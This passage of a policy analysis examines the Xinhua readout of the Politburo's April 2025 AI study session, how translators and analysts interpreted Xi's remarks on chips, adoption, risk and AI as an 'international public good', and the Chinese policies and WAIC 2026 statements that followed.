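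The disagreement over risk is partly about what the word means. ChinaTalk describes both Politburo lecturers on AI as "vocal on potential risks" and likens Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two prominent scientists who warn that AI could escape human control. Zheng did talk about risk before 2025, but his remarks about a double-edged sword and disasters were general, and his more technical work from those years deals with unreliable machines, unexplained decisions and road accidents. An earlier speech could still disprove Concordia AI's statement that he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety, but the known texts support that statement better than they support the comparison with Bengio and Hinton.

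Zheng's WAIC warning makes it somewhat more likely that he was thinking about loss of control in April, but it doesn't establish that he raised it in the lecture. He gave the warning three months after the session, to a different audience, and party staff had not rehearsed him in the same way. By then Xi had spoken publicly about the risks of AI, which may have encouraged Zheng to say more. Before the warning, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, both of Concordia AI, had written in DigiChina that it was "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the session covered frontier risks. The Pudong lecture came more than 14 months after the session, and by then the technology and Zheng's opinion of it could have changed.

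Zheng's standing may explain the choice of him as lecturer better than any single opinion he held. He was a former university president and a party congress delegate with decades of experience advising the state, and he could teach AI to people outside the field. Those qualities would have made him a safe choice for a lecture on almost any part of AI.

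## The official readout, how it was read and what followed

On 26 April 2025, Xinhua published its readout of the session. Six of its eight paragraphs summarise Xi's speech. Several English translations exist, and they change the meaning of the Chinese text in a few places.

### Xi's remarks in order

The readout opens by calling on China to use its "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), in which the state directs resources to chosen technologies but relies heavily on firms and markets. It says China should be self-reliant, emphasise applications, and guide AI's healthy and orderly development in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction.

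Xi then said that China's overall AI capability had leapt forward in recent years, but that shortcomings remained in basic theory and key core technologies. He told officials to face these gaps, work harder on research, industry and applications, and improve regulation, so that China would hold the initiative in developing and governing AI.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, left the sentence about shortcomings out of its web translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In that version, a call to "face disparities head-on" directly follows praise for China's progress, with no explanation of the disparities. The sentence appears in Sinocism's translation and in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025).

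On technology, Xi said that gaining an advantage in AI required breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He wanted the country to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, which includes operating systems and the tools programmers use to run models on a chip. He also wanted China to build AI hardware and software that work together and are "independent and controllable" (自主可控), meaning that foreign suppliers or governments cannot cut off China's access to them. A lab that gives up Nvidia's chips also has to replace Nvidia's software, which is presumably why Xi wanted China to develop the two together. He added that AI should change how scientists do research in every field.

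He named four Chinese advantages for industry: plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. He said companies should lead the work, together with universities, research institutes and users, to upgrade traditional industries and open up new ones. He also asked for coordinated construction of computing infrastructure and more data sharing.

The paragraph on policy support covers intellectual property, taxes and public spending, government procurement, access to facilities, and finance for technology. Xi called for AI education at every stage of schooling and for the general public. He also wanted better research support, careers and evaluation methods for specialists.

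Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. The translations use "unprecedented" for both, but the Chinese uses two different words. The word for the risks, 前所未遇, literally means "never before encountered", so it describes them as new more than as large. He said officials should speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and build systems for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

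Xi ended by discussing international cooperation. He said AI can be an "international public good" (国际公共产品) that benefits humanity, and that China should help countries of the Global South build their technical abilities. He also called on governments to align their strategies, rules and standards and to agree soon on a global framework with broad support.

Translators differed most over the party's set phrases:

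| Chinese phrase | CSET | CSIS | Sinocism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 新型举国体制 | new structure for leveraging national capabilities | new national system | new type of nationwide system |
| 自主可控 | autonomously controllable | autonomous, controllable | independent, controllable |
| 赢得优势 | win superiority | gain an advantage | gain the advantage |
| 做好科技金融文章 | do a good job of writing S&T financing documents | improve technology finance design | make good use of science and technology finance |

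CSET's translation "autonomously controllable" could suggest a machine that controls itself, but the phrase is about supply. "Win superiority" is stronger than the Chinese, which uses an ordinary word for an advantage. The last phrase is an idiom, and Xi was using it to ask for better funding of technology, not for written documents.

### What was new and what was missing

Much of the speech repeated themes from 2018, such as weak basic research, plentiful data and the need for talent. The clearest change of emphasis was the term "application-oriented", which appears in the headline. The 2018 readout had similar phrases about needs and problems, but less prominently. ChinaTalk read the new wording as being more about spreading existing technology than inventing new technology. The references to AI in scientific research and to the "industries of the future" were also new, as was the paragraph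 on international cooperation.

The readout has a separate paragraph on risk. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in DigiChina's forum, called this unusual for such a high-level document. The paragraph is only two sentences long, the same as the 2018 passage on safety, but it stands on its own and is more specific. Xi named three things for officials to build, whereas in 2018 he had asked in general terms for better analysis and prevention of risks.

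The readout never mentions language models, generative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Helen Toner found it strikingly consistent with earlier party statements, given how much the technology had changed. She added that the leaders were clearly aware of recent developments, because Chinese regulators had been writing rules for generative AI. Concordia AI noted that four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai start-up centre with a strong focus on large models. The omission is therefore weak evidence of what interested him. Party staff may have preferred a general term that covers every kind of AI.

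### Later measures and the session

The later documents that name or quote the session, such as Beijing Institute of Technology's reading list and Wang and Zhang's article, are study materials and commentary rather than policy measures.

The closest match among policies is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the detailed plan for the AI Plus programme, dated 21 August 2025. Its full Chinese text contains several phrases from the readout, including the entire formula on monitoring, warning and emergency response. The plan doesn't mention the session, and the government had started AI Plus a year before the Politburo met.

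The legislature's amendment to the Cybersecurity Law is a similar case. According to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2025), officials first consulted the public on it in 2022, and lawmakers passed it on 28 October 2025, adding a clause on AI only at the second reading that month. In remarks quoted in CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), the legislature's spokesman, Wang Xiang, explained the clause in words close to Xi's, calling AI a strategic technology that was leading a new technological revolution, but did not mention the session. The shared wording shows that officials had adopted Xi's language, but they might have taken the same steps without the session.

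### Adoption or supremacy

Kristy Loke thought Xi's main aim was the adoption of AI. She linked the emphasis on applications to a principle he introduced in 2020, that economic needs should guide research. In her view, Chinese leaders believe they can win the competition with the United States by using AI widely, without racing to build AGI. She argued that this explains why the government responded to ChatGPT with market reforms and wider access to data and computing power, rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen companies.

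Paul Triolo focused on the sentence about chips. He read it as a response to what Chinese leaders probably saw as an existential threat, that of falling behind in AI while Washington tried to isolate them. He concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Sinocism called the same sentence bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, and expected the US and China to build separate AI systems even if Washington loosened its export controls.

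The readout is compatible with both views. A country that wants AI in every factory needs a secure supply of chips to run it, so a drive for domestic chips doesn't necessarily mean a race to build the most powerful model. ChinaTalk found no single technological goal in the speech, but noted that national planning of computing power would also suit a push for AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought Chinese policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

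The policies that followed fit Loke's reading better. The AI Plus plan targets more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Most of the plan deals with uses of AI, and one clause covers chips. The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies then issued a plan for factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

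But Triolo was right about the importance of chips, and the best ones were still scarce in China in mid-2026. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) described limited access to leading chips for training, running and safety-testing models. Huawei was offering a domestic alternative, the Atlas 950 system, which it showed in Shanghai in July. The system is designed to link up to 8,192 Huawei chips to work as one large computer.

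Chinese companies still built very large models despite the scarcity. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month and said its 2.8 trillion parameters would make it the world's largest open-source model. They do not say which chips Moonshot used, so the release is evidence of what Chinese labs could build but not of their independence from foreign suppliers.

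### A shift on risk or a louder restatement

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the passage on risk Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date, and thought the specific measures signalled "imminent regulatory action". He also took the passage as a sign that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's equivalent of a national AI safety institute, was gaining influence. ChinaTalk thought the passage resembled documents the association had circulated at the Paris AI summit earlier in 2025. One of them proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

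Wagner and Zhou thought the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position. They found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan, which the government revised in February 2025. They also doubted that the speech would speed up new rules much, because the standards agencies already had detailed work plans. Concordia AI's own newsletter was closer to Singer's view. It said that few high-level Chinese documents had been so specific about how to keep AI safe, and that new rules might come sooner.

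Official concern about AI predated the session. Ten days earlier, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had called in a *Qiushi* essay for stronger assessment and prevention of AI risks. Xi's speech gave that concern more authority. The disagreement is partly about whether new language from the top leader counts as a shift before any rules change.

For about a year the rules changed little. The AI Plus plan repeated Xi's formula, but the dangers it named were opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination. The new clause in the Cybersecurity Law, which Wang Xiang described as a statement of principle, supports research and infrastructure as well as ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. A standard on AI emergency response, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* listed in the autumn of 2025, came closer to what Xi had asked for. China still had no general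 AI law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* had reported "no rush" to pass one in the 2025 legislative plans, and in October 2026 the drafts under discussion still came from experts.

Xi (2026) went further in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote at WAIC on 17 July 2026. He repeated the formula on monitoring, warning and emergency response, said that AI must always remain under human control, and called for better measures to prevent "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's forum on the speech, called this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She was not sure he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to politics, cybersecurity or domestic technology. In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's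 AI regulator had also raised loss of control.

So Wagner and Zhou described April 2025 more accurately, while Singer was right about the direction but too early about the rules. Xi may also have said more in April than Xinhua printed. Arcesati noted that Xi had warned of loss of control at a study session in January 2026, when discussing future technologies in general. The official summary of that session, in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), mentions only guarding against "related risks". She may have drawn on the fuller text of the speech that *Qiushi* printed later. If so, the absence of "loss of control" from the April 2025 readout is weak evidence that Xi didn't use the term then.

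### AI as an "international public good"

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Preventing a global AI disaster would fit this definition well, because every country would benefit whether or not it helped. Singer thought Xi had borrowed the idea from AI safety scientists, and he pointed to a 2024 statement made in Venice by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts.

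Such an influence could plausibly have come through Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has lectured at three Politburo study sessions. He was lead author on a report that described AI safety as a "global public good" and was in the group behind the Venice statement. ChinaTalk traced this connection but thought Xi meant something else. The scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, whereas Xi was talking about AI itself, in a paragraph on helping poorer countries acquire it.

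ChinaTalk also noted that Xi said "international" (国际), while Xinhua's English report used "global", the word that Singer quoted. In Chinese, "global" suggests the whole world together, while "international" only means between countries, some of which may be treated better than others. ChinaTalk's cynical paraphrase was "work with China on AI, you'll get a good deal". The adjective alone is weak evidence for that reading, but the rest of the readout's paragraph supports it. Sinocism likewise read the paragraph as a clever answer to the US plan to ration advanced chips by country.

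Later events mostly support ChinaTalk's reading. The AI Plus plan used Xi's phrase to introduce a passage on open-source technology and cooperation on computing power, data and talent. In his WAIC speech, Xi described China as a provider of international public goods. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and offered 30 countries an AI weather-warning system.

The day before the speech, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its purpose, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), includes developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", the same phrase as in the April 2025 readout. A Xinhua commentary emphasised helping the Global South develop AI faster. The organisation also has a role in governance,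 so it could still take up the scientists' concerns about safety.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China saw it as a way to steer developing countries toward Chinese AI, and said she wouldn't be convinced it was gaining traction until a broader range of countries joined. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).
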